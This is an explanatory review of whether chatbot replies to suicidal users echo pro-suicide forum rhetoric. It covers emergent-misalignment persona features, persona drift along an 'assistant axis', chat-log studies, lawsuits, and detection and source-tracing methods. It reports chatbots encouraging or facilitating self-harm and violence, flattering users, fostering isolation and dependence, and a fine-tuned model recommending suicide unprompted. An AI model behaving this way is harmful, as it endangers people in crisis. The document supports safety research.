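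The result also complicates the idea that evidence in a conversation multiplies turn by turn. Under the mixture formula, five cues should count for about as much in one message as they do spread over five. One reason they might not is that the model's own earlier replies are part of the context. If it has already ignored four cues, the most probable next reply may be that of an assistant that ignores such cues.

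It isn't clear how much longer conversations worsen models' replies, or why. In *DistressBench* (2026), models scored 0.685 on tasks with several turns and 0.742 on tasks with one, but the paper doesn't attribute the difference to length, because the longer tasks may simply be harder. The paper withdrew its analysis of how replies deteriorate from turn to turn after clinicians' ratings of individual turns agreed hardly better than chance (a kappa of about 0.03), although the same clinicians agreed reasonably well about the final replies (0.64).

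### Persona features

A model's replies can't show whether it was still playing the assistant when it wrote them, so researchers have looked for evidence inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied why GPT-4o starts giving malicious answers on other subjects after fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject, such as car maintenance.

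They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a small number of components. Theirs had 2.1 million components, or features, with only 64 active for any one token. They trained it on the activations of the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining text, and then searched in four steps:

1. They gave 44 test prompts to GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning and recorded which features had become more active.
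2. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and added each one in turn to the original model's activations, a technique called steering.
3. They kept the ten features that most strongly made the original model malicious, and checked that subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.
4. They read the texts that activated each of these features most.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm or to conflict in fiction. None of the feature descriptions mentions suicide or self-harm forums. Wang and colleagues think the model learns many characters in pretraining and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens the bad ones. This is a kind of recall, but the characters recalled are villains and mockers, whose manner is very different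 from the quiet approval common on pro-suicide forums.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four open models. Similar fine-tuning strengthened features for manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features for crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. Weakening some of the latter features could lead a model to treat a suicidal user badly even if it had learned nothing from a pro-suicide or pro-self-harm forum.

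In the OpenAI paper, Wang and colleagues tested an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every question, without the usual safety examples. On the 44 prompts, 7% of its replies were malicious or dangerous. In about half of those, the model recommended suicide and gave instructions to a user who had asked how to handle an ordinary problem in their life.

Sycophancy can't explain these replies, because the user had not raised suicide, and they were poor counselling. Wang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the company's having trained this version to answer requests for self-harm instructions, among other things. Fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made such replies more frequent. In Calloway's sample, members of pro-suicide forums almost never encourage suicide in somebody who hasn't asked about it. The replies do so, which is why they are so alarming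 and also how they differ from the forum posts, although they look like recall at first. Post-training is enough to explain why the replies came up, but not where the model learned their content.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), measures how far a model is from its usual character during a conversation. The work, from a research programme of Anthropic's, used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had it answer the same 240 questions under five different instructions per role. They averaged the model's activations over its answers in each role, and did the same for answers it gave as itself. The axis is the difference between two averages:

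v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation over all the roles)

Projecting the activations of any later reply onto v gives a number that is high when the model is close to its default assistant and low when it is closer to the other roles.

Other language models then played users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. The tested models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Disclosures of emotional vulnerability were among the messages that most reliably preceded this movement, which is called persona drift.

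The drift appears to depend mostly on the user's latest message rather than build up slowly. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A model can therefore return to its usual character as soon as the user asks a practical question. In emotional conversations, it keeps moving away from that character largely because the messages stay emotional or become more so.

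Models were more likely to give harmful replies when they were further from the assistant. When Lu and colleagues put a model into a role and then asked it a harmful question, its position on the axis correlated moderately with how often it complied (r = 0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied more, so a low value on the axis does not show which character the model has adopted.

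The roles at the far end of the axis include bards, hermits and ghosts, and steering a model strongly in that direction often produces mystical, theatrical prose. The roles Lu and colleagues describe don't include a member of a pro-suicide forum, so a model's position on the axis doesn't show whether an emotional conversation has moved it towards that role.

The simple version of the counselling explanation fits this evidence less well. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. If a distressed user merely brought out a trained counselling manner, the model should stay near that end, but it moves away towards something less professional.

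In one case study, Qwen presented itself as a simulated user's only companion, supported the user's withdrawal from other people and missed a possible reference to suicide. In the other, a user had become attached to Llama, which eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world and described this as an escape from pain.

Llama's reply presents death as relief, as pro-suicide forums do, but novels, hymns and condolence cards also commonly describe death as release from suffering. The wording may have been recalled from training data, but any of these sources could have supplied it. The reply also agrees with a wish the user had just expressed, so sycophancy is enough to explain the endorsement. Researchers set up both conversations to look for harmful replies, so the examples show that models can produce them but not how often a real user would receive one.

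Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations with a limit on how far the model could move. At several layers, they changed the activation h according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the model is above τ, nothing happens. If it is below, the formula moves it back up to τ. On a separate set of prompts that use a role to obtain harmful answers, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability.

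The replayed conversations used the same user messages, word for word. Qwen still offered emotional support but suggested contact with other people, and Llama identified the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. Both models remained warm but dropped the endorsement, so in these two cases at least, comforting the user did not require agreeing with them.

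## What real conversations and court filings show

In most of the experiments so far, researchers or other language models played the distressed user. Real conversations are harder to obtain because companies keep them private and few people want to share them. But two studies from 2026 examined large collections of them, and people suing OpenAI and Character.AI have included parts of others in court filings.

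In the logs, chatbots sometimes encouraged or assisted self-harm after a user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The logs provide much less evidence about whether those replies resembled forum rhetoric, because neither study was designed to measure that.

### Logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some participants answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people with such experiences. Several had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusional thinking. Most conversations were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

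After reading samples of the logs, the researchers defined 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or discouraging self-harm. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message from 0 to 10 for fit with each code. A code applied if the message scored at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about harm. The researchers also coded 560 messages themselves. Their majority labels matched the model's moderately well (a kappa of 0.57), about as well as their individual labels matched one another's (0.61). Two of them also read all 81 user messages that the model had labelled as suicidal, and confirmed the label for 69.

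After those messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The figures add up to more than 100% because a chatbot could do more than one of these in the same case.

The 9.9% is hard to compare with counts from forums. Moore and colleagues define the code as giving methods or guidance that enable self-harm, but they also describe the result as encouragement. Calloway's scheme separates the two, and on the pro-suicide forum, giving methods or guidance was about eight times as common as encouragement. A reply that presented death as a relief but gave no guidance might not count. Moore and colleagues also checked only a sample of the codes for chatbot messages, so a few errors could change the figure noticeably. The 69 messages came from at most 19 people,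 and a few of them may have written most of the messages.

The figure also doesn't estimate the risk to a typical user, since these people took part because something had gone wrong. Their logs are valuable because some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over a few months, far more than in any laboratory test. One of them died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

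Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbot messages in these conversations by one of their figures, and more than 80% by another. Their definition is broad. It includes summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages and which good counsellors also do. Chatbots also attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, which is harder to defend.

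For comparison, after 82 messages in which users spoke of hurting other people, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. They encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3% of cases according to one part of the paper and 17% according to another. One user wanted revenge on an AI company that they believed had killed their AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first and left revenge open as a second step.

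A model could not have learned that reply from a pro-suicide forum. The reply builds on the user's own story, so sycophancy and role-play explain it better than recall of forum posts, and they could also explain some of the replies about suicide. The chatbots did discourage self-harm far more often than violence, which suggests that developers had trained them more thoroughly on self-harm.

### A random sample from a mental-health app

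Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Four of the six authors work for its maker, Slingshot AI. They drew 20,000 sessions at random, half from September 2025 and half from December, and looked for users at risk whom the app had failed to refer to help:

1. A language model judged each session four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 800 sessions, using a stricter threshold in December than in September.
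2. Ash's separate safety classifier had already detected 456 of these.
3. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80.
4. In 77 of those 80, Ash itself had given the user a crisis line or similar resources.

The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user's wording was ambiguous. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no crisis line. In the last, Ash calmed the user down without mentioning any resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had passed. Ash failed to refer these users to help, but these descriptions don't suggest that it encouraged self-harm.

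Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800 sessions. This figure is misleadingly low because clinicians had found no risk in 264 of those sessions. Among the sessions where clinicians confirmed a risk, the rate is 3 out of 80, or 3.75%, although those 80 were also the difficult cases that the safety classifier had missed.

As a further check, clinicians reviewed 600 sessions chosen at random from the full set. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash gave resources in all six. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with only six cases the true failure rate could be as high as 46%.

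These results concern referral, and a chatbot can provide a crisis line while still endorsing a user's reasons for wanting to die. The closest comparison in Moore and colleagues' study is therefore the 56.4% of cases with discouragement or referral, not the 9.9%. Even that comparison is rough, because one study counts sessions and the other counts what followed individual messages.

The sample represents ordinary use of Ash, but people choose Ash for mental-health support, and its maker designed it for crises. On test prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time, compared with 8.2% to 44% for six general-purpose models. Stamatis and colleagues tested those models without the extra safeguards that a finished product may have, so the real gap could be smaller. Still, Ash's record is not a good guide to what happens when somebody in despair writes to a general-purpose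 chatbot, and most people who do so are in neither sample.

### The suits against OpenAI

Court filings describe more of the conversations that ended badly, but they give only one side's account of the chatbot's replies. Frances and Pierre (2026) report at least 10 suits against OpenAI and Character.AI by the end of 2025. The suits involved six adults and four minors, and seven of these ten people had died by suicide.

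Two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs claim the company released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases under one judge. Their plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

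More suits followed. In June, a mother alleged that ChatGPT's design had led to her daughter's suicide, as CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports. In July, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that the chatbot had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In October, the attorneys general of eight states sued over ChatGPT's effects on children, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

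Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations behind the 2025 suits, announced three more on 16 October. Two of the plaintiffs say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. They say a police investigation found no cause in his family or emotional life.

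OpenAI has responded partly by changing its product. Moore and colleagues report that in August 2025 it described plans to make ChatGPT more empathetic, point users to crisis lines and pass conversations to human reviewers when a user signals a risk of physical harm. Lawyers for the Habib family say that ChatGPT is built to maximise engagement. Moore and colleagues write that chatbot companies often deny this. The researchers also found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, though this correlation can't establish what the companies intended.

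By mid-October 2026, the coordinated proceeding was still growing. Tech Justice Law expected its three new cases to join.

### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create characters and chat with them. The best-known suit against it came from the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after one of its chatbots allegedly encouraged him. The company and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its two founders, settled that case in January 2026. Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026) reports that the parties to a Texas suit announced a settlement the same month and expected it to resolve similar cases.

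Kentucky sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the service encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation, that its chatbots trivialise self-harm, and that the company put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing.

On 7 October the state filed an unredacted version, which describes several conversations from 2025. IT之家's *聊天机器人怂恿用户自残、挨饿* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, gives three examples. One chatbot allegedly insulted the appearance of a user who was unhappy about it, and recommended extreme food restriction. Another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm, presenting it as a way to feel more alive. In the third, a user complained to the company's help centre in March 2025 about a chatbot that mocked them as mentally ill and told them to kill themselves.

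The complaint to the help centre is somewhat stronger evidence than the other two because the user made it long before the state sued. The state alleges that some of the users were children, but does not give every user's age.

Google says that it had no part in developing Character.AI's products. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025, but Kentucky replies that a child can get around this with a false date of birth. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that a journalist tried and failed to reproduce the alleged behaviour after the company had added further safety measures. One person's test of the later product is weak evidence of how it behaved in 2025.

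In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), published on 12 October, the company announced that it had filed for bankruptcy to arrange a court-supervised sale and would close the service if no suitable buyer came forward. It cited legal and regulatory difficulties among the reasons.

### How the replies compare with forum rhetoric

The table sets both kinds of evidence against the seven features that recur in studies of pro-suicide and pro-self-harm communities.

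| Feature | Did Moore and colleagues code chatbots' replies for it? | Do the accounts of the suits above mention it? | What else could produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death as solution | No | Yes, for ChatGPT | Philosophy, religion, fiction; agreement with the user |
| Autonomy framing | No | No | Agreement with the user |
| Even-handed good wishes | No | No | Farewells in fiction; a trained habit of being supportive |
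| Practical help | Yes | Yes, for both companies | Factual text, combined with a failure to refuse |
| Euphemism | No | No | Copying the user's words |
| Normalisation | No | Yes, for Character.AI | Role-play; casual talk anywhere on the web |
| Distrust of intervention | Partly, as claims to understand the user better than others do | Partly, as encouragement to withdraw from people | Romantic fiction; training that rewards attachment |

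A feature marked "no" in the third column may still be present in the conversations, because journalists and lawyers summarise long complaints in a few lines and tend to choose the most shocking messages. They could easily leave out a quiet remark that the decision belongs to the user, although such a remark is more typical of a pro-suicide forum than an insult is.

**Practical help** with suicide or self-harm has the best support, since it appears in the logs as well as the allegations. But it's weak evidence of a forum's influence, because a model can learn the same facts from many other sources and provide them when it should have refused.

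**Death as solution** appears most clearly in the Habib case. If the family's lawyers are right that ChatGPT raised the idea first, sycophancy cannot explain where the idea came from, although it could explain why the conversations continued in the same direction. This allegation therefore comes closest to recall.

Recall from a forum is still not the most likely explanation. Philosophers and religious writers described life as suffering, and death as release, long before the internet existed. A philosophical argument put to a healthy teenager has more in common with their books than with forum members' posts about their own troubles. Only a complete transcript of the three months of conversations could show whether the argument was "unprompted", as the lawyers say, or whether the boy had hinted at the idea earlier.

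**Normalisation** best fits the Kentucky example in which the chatbot presents self-harm as a way to feel alive. The user was already considering self-harm, so the chatbot may have been agreeing with them, but it could have come up with the justification itself. Fiction, clinical writing about self-harm, and posts on ordinary support forums also describe this feeling.

**Distrust of intervention** takes a different form in chatbots. Forum members criticise services, whereas the chatbots in the logs sometimes claimed to understand or support the user as nobody else could. Both messages can discourage a person from seeking help, but the chatbots' claims are about their relationship with the user and don't depend on any view of psychiatry. In Moore and colleagues' study, every participant expressed affection for the chatbot in some form, and the chatbot claimed to have feelings in nearly all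 of the logs.

**Euphemisms** and other coded language need not come from a community. One Ash user had invented a private system of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in these symbols, the safety classifier missed it. A reply that copied the symbols would have looked like insider slang to anyone who read it without the rest of the conversation. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can miss euphemisms for suicide, so their logs may contain more than 69 suicidal messages.

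The insults that Kentucky describes aren't on the list. Coercion was very rare on the forum that Calloway studied, but abusive users of anonymous boards and comment sections often tell people to kill themselves. The recommendation to restrict food somewhat resembles advice in communities that promote eating disorders, but the mockery could come from bullying anywhere, real or fictional.

The hostility could also come from the characters that Character.AI's chatbots play. The chatbots are in character from the start, so they can speak as somebody else without any persona drift. If a user creates a cruel character, the model should predict cruel replies. The accounts of the unredacted complaint don't identify the characters involved, so this explanation remains only a possibility.

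### What the filings can and cannot establish

Lawyers select the passages that best support their case, so their examples can't show how often such replies occur. Kentucky says Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, too many for a handful of conversations from 2025 to establish a rate. If the transcripts are genuine, though, they show that models can produce such replies under more realistic conditions than a researcher's elaborate prompt.

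Logs and transcripts record what a model wrote, and at best what the user had written first, but they don't show what text the model learned from. The introduction and description of the parties in Kentucky's January complaint mention training data only in a footnote, which defines a large language model as one trained on vast amounts of text and code. In those sections, the state focuses on haste and design, alleging, for example, that the founders launched the service before completing safety work they had endorsed.

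The plaintiffs in the November 2025 suits against OpenAI similarly blame sycophancy and an early release. Their account could be correct whether GPT-4o's training data contained a great deal of text from pro-suicide forums or none. To win a product liability case, they need to show that a defect in the product caused harm, but they don't need to show which documents the model learned its wording from. Still, the suits could force OpenAI to hand over internal records, which could include training data that outside researchers have never been able to examine.

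## How to detect community rhetoric and trace its source

Tools for detecting forum rhetoric in a chatbot's reply recognise explicit text fairly well but often miss quiet approval. Tracing the reply's source is harder. Searches and mathematical estimates can suggest where the reply came from, but only retraining the model without the suspected text can show that the text caused the reply.

### Comparing word frequencies

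The simplest method is to compare how often two communities use each word, but it is easy to do badly. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows this with US Senate speeches about abortion. When the researchers subtracted one party's rate of using each word from the other's, words such as "to" and "the" topped the lists, because the rates of common words differ a lot by chance. When they used ratios, rare words topped the lists instead. Republicans' odds of using "April" were 7.4 times Democrats' odds, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

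Their solution has two parts. They add imaginary counts that reflect how common each word is in general, and they divide the result by its uncertainty. For a word in two collections of text, 1 and 2, the difference in log-odds is

δ = ln[(y₁ + α) ÷ (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) ÷ (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

where y is the word's count, n is the total number of words in the collection, α is the word's imaginary count and α₀ is the sum of all the imaginary counts. The variance of δ is roughly 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α), and dividing δ by the square root of the variance gives a z-score. For a single word, chance alone rarely produces a z-score above 2 or below −2.

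Suppose a gardening forum and a cooking forum contain 100,000 words each, and the researcher adds 10,000 imaginary words to both.

| Word | Gardening forum | Cooking forum | Imaginary count | δ | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,100 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| soil | 90 | 9 | 1 | 2.21 | 6.6 |
| trowel | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.43 | 1.1 |

"The" has the largest difference in counts and "trowel" has the largest ratio, but only "soil" has a high z-score.

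To find a pro-suicide forum's rhetoric this way, a researcher should compare it with a support forum, because a comparison with general web text would mostly turn up words about death and sadness. Even then, words reveal subjects more readily than opinions. *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* (2020) used the method to find words typical of different ways of framing the news. The top five for "crime and punishment" were "police", "prosecutors", "charges", "officers" and "arrested", which don't show whether a writer favours harsher or milder sentences.

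A reply can treat suicide as a personal decision without using unusual words. Many analysts delete very common words before they start, which makes such replies harder to detect. Monroe and colleagues point out that this would remove "her" from a debate about abortion. Pronouns may also be the main difference between a reply that leaves the decision to the user and one that offers company.

### Classifiers and moderation categories

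A classifier learns from labelled examples to label new texts. Chatbot developers already use classifiers to enforce their rules. OpenAI's moderation service returns separate scores for self-harm in general, self-harm intent and self-harm instructions. Developers can use it to score a model's output as well as the user's message.

The instructions category overlaps with the practical help that members of pro-suicide forums often give. No category specifically covers the argument that suicide is a right, equal good wishes whether someone lives or dies, or distrust of people who try to help. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports scores of 0.673 for instructions and 0.826 for intent. The score summarises how many flags are correct as the classifier catches more of the harmful texts, and a perfect score is 1.

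Moderation systems do much worse when the harm lies in how someone responds to a troubled person. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems on 258 counselling transcripts, 104 of which were examples of poor counselling. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 34% of the harmful cases, OpenAI's service 9% and Google's ShieldGemma 3%.

Llama Guard caught more harmful cases mainly because it flagged more cases overall. About 90% of its flags came from a category for specialised advice, which counsellors give routinely. Balanced accuracy, which averages a system's success on harmful and harmless cases, was 0.51 to 0.53 for all three, and guessing would score 0.5. A small model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned for the task caught 51% of the harmful cases, but its balanced accuracy of 0.58 implies that it also flagged about 35% of the harmless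 ones.

The recall figures are consistent with a test of as few as 35 harmful cases, so they are imprecise. The counsellors were human rather than language models, and bad counselling is a much broader category than approval of suicide. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a low moderation score as evidence that a reply is safe.

Other tools measure the risk to the writer rather than the harm a text can do to its reader. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) had a psychiatrist grade 516 posts from a Reddit crisis community on four levels, from a passing mention of suicide to a past or imminent attempt. OpenAI's moderation scores separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 of 0.86. Across all four levels, their average F1 was only 0.395 because they put too many posts in the top level. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.562 with a clinical rubric,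 though the rubric was written by the same psychiatrist who graded the posts.

Even a perfect version of this tool would be unsuitable for chatbots' replies, because a chatbot is not at risk of suicide and its most dangerous reply may express no distress.

*Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) grades posts by their danger to readers, which is closer to what a researcher needs here. Medical experts sorted 452 Korean posts into five levels (illegal, harmful, potentially harmful, harmless, and unrelated to suicide) with 25 subcategories. GPT-4 identified illegal posts with an F1 of 0.66, and illegal or harmful posts together with an F1 of 0.77.

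GPT-4 worked from a machine translation into English. Park and colleagues found 30 errors in how it translated specialised language in the 111 illegal or harmful posts, 12 of them in abbreviations that users had adopted to evade moderators. A classifier that has never encountered a community's coded language is likely to make similar mistakes.

Classifiers can also mistake recovery posts for promotion. *A Novel Site-Agnostic Multimodal Deep Learning Model to Identify Pro-Eating Disorder Content* (2023) reports that a classifier labelled 128 of 447 posts from recovery communities as promoting eating disorders. The paper interprets this as evidence that such communities contain a lot of harmful material, and cites earlier research that found the same. However, some of the 128 posts may be from people describing an illness they are trying to recover from, and we can't tell how many from the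 count alone.

Implicit approval is probably the hardest to detect. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compares four harmful cases, and the chatbot was warm in three of them. The paper also describes a reply that offered crisis resources while validating the user's belief, and argues that the resources don't make up for the validation.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) used probes to test whether four small models represent posts about self-harm differently from other posts. They took two sets of social media posts, half of them about self-harm. For each layer of each model, they recorded the activations at the last token of every post and trained a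 probe to distinguish the self-harm posts from the others.

They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen self-harm post higher than a randomly chosen other post, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the best layer for each model, which was always the last or second to last.

| Model | AUC on X-Sensitive (400 posts) | AUC on SH-Detection (600 posts) |
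|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The choice of posts mattered more than the choice of model. On X-Sensitive, the posts that the probes missed mostly used figurative language, came from news or legal contexts, or referred to popular culture. The false alarms were mainly mental-health advocacy, posts that began with a content warning, and accounts of someone else's crisis. A detector of pro-suicide rhetoric most needs to avoid flagging these kinds of harmless text.

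The X-Sensitive scores may be slightly inflated, because the comparison posts contained no sensitive material of any kind and a probe could do well partly by detecting sensitive subjects in general. The experiment also didn't test whether the activations distinguish approval of self-harm from support for someone who is struggling. A probe trained on replies from pro-suicide forums and support forums could test that.

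Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also looked for a single direction in the activations that separates the two kinds of post. The directions they found in early and late layers had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.14 to 0.38 (identical directions would score 1). In Gemma, the probe did well even though the averages of the two kinds of post were fairly close together, which suggests that the information is spread over many directions. Software that monitors only one direction in one layer could therefore miss a lot.

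### Coding what a reply does

Coding replies by speech act, as Calloway did with forum posts, comes closest to capturing the rhetoric. A coder who reads the user's message and the reply together can recognise that a gentle answer accepts a plan to die, which can't be detected with a word list.

Coding posts by hand is slow and distressing. Language models can do much of this work if they are given good instructions. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the names of their categories, it identified illegal or harmful posts with an F1 of 0.38. Full descriptions of the categories and subcategories raised the F1 to 0.59.

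More elaborate prompting doesn't always help. When Krishnan and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before answering, its average F1 on long Reddit posts fell from 0.562 to 0.435, but its accuracy on short sentences written by clinicians rose from 72% to 77%. Researchers should compare a model's coding with human coding on actual chatbot replies before they rely on it.

Two precautions would make the results more convincing. Coders should note whether the user had already introduced each feature. They should also receive the chatbot's replies mixed with replies from pro-suicide and support forums, without knowing where each came from. If they can't tell the two kinds of forum apart, their judgments of the chatbot are not very reliable.

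### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful replies (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). Out of 100,000 replies,

- 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 95 of them
- 99,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 999 of them

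The share of flags that are correct is 95 ÷ (95 + 999), or about 9%.

The detector is still useful because people can read 1,094 flagged replies instead of all 100,000. But reporting the flagged share, 1.1%, as the rate of harm would overstate that rate about elevenfold.

Subtracting the expected false alarms gives the right answer only if researchers know the specificity very precisely. If it were really 98.9%, the detector would flag about 100 more harmless replies, and the corrected estimate would be twice the true rate. Researchers also need to measure specificity on conversations like the ones they are studying, because a detector that rarely flags harmless replies about recipes may flag many when people discuss their recovery.

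### Searching the training data

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for phrases from a reply. Reading through trillions of tokens for every phrase would take far too long. Infini-gram, a search engine for such datasets, therefore sorts all positions in the data by the text that follows them, so that finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. *OLMoTrace* uses infini-gram in four steps:

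1. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and to contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the reply.

For the largest OLMo 2 model, the system covers 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training examples, and takes about 4.5 seconds per reply. It runs on a server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk space.

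*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the storage needed for such searches. Its index is 44% of the size of the text, whereas infini-gram's is about six times the size of the text. A single machine could index 46 terabytes in 50 days. The indexed text includes two open training datasets, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025.

Text search could help measure how much forum text is in pretraining data. To check whether test questions have leaked onto the web, Xu and colleagues cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and count how many occur there. A researcher with a sample of posts from a pro-suicide forum could do the same to estimate how much of the forum an open dataset contains, including posts copied to other websites. Such searches need some care, since *OLMoTrace* acknowledges that its system could make toxic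 text easier to find.

Exact search is much worse at tracing an argument the model has paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because every new name interrupted the match.

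An argument paraphrased from a forum would produce few long matches, while a common expression of sympathy would match a huge number of unrelated pages. The absence of a long, distinctive match is therefore very weak evidence that a model's output did not come from a forum.

### Influence functions

Influence functions are a way to estimate the effect of training text without retraining the model. They approximate how much the model's prediction of a reply r would change if a document z had been missing from its training data:

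I(z, r) = ∇L(r)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is low when the model predicts a text well. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. If the same parameter changes help the model predict both z and r, the two gradients point in similar directions and the score is high. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the model's current parameters, and its inverse adjusts for some parameters being easier to shift than others.

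H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it, and even the approximation is slow. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on an Nvidia H100, a high-end graphics processor, or 7.5 hours with a smaller stand-in model and some other shortcuts. At those rates, scoring the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches would take about 670,000 hours, or 35,000 with the shortcuts.

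The scores also often misidentify which training text affects the output. Coalson and colleagues trained a small model on a billion tokens of web text, removed the documents scored as most influential on toxic outputs, and retrained it. Removing up to a tenth of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at ordinary prediction.

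Many high-scoring documents contained common words and punctuation unrelated to toxicity. To help correct for this, Coalson and colleagues subtracted each document's influence on harmless outputs. A researcher studying forum rhetoric could similarly subtract a document's influence on a supportive reply to the same message.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on cases where they knew the right answer. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained matching models on the same data without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. When only the model with the full data had learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those they had removed.

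| What the model had learned | Correct sentences in the top ten, best influence method |
|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are" | 86% |
| Correct use of words such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a large open collection of text | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |
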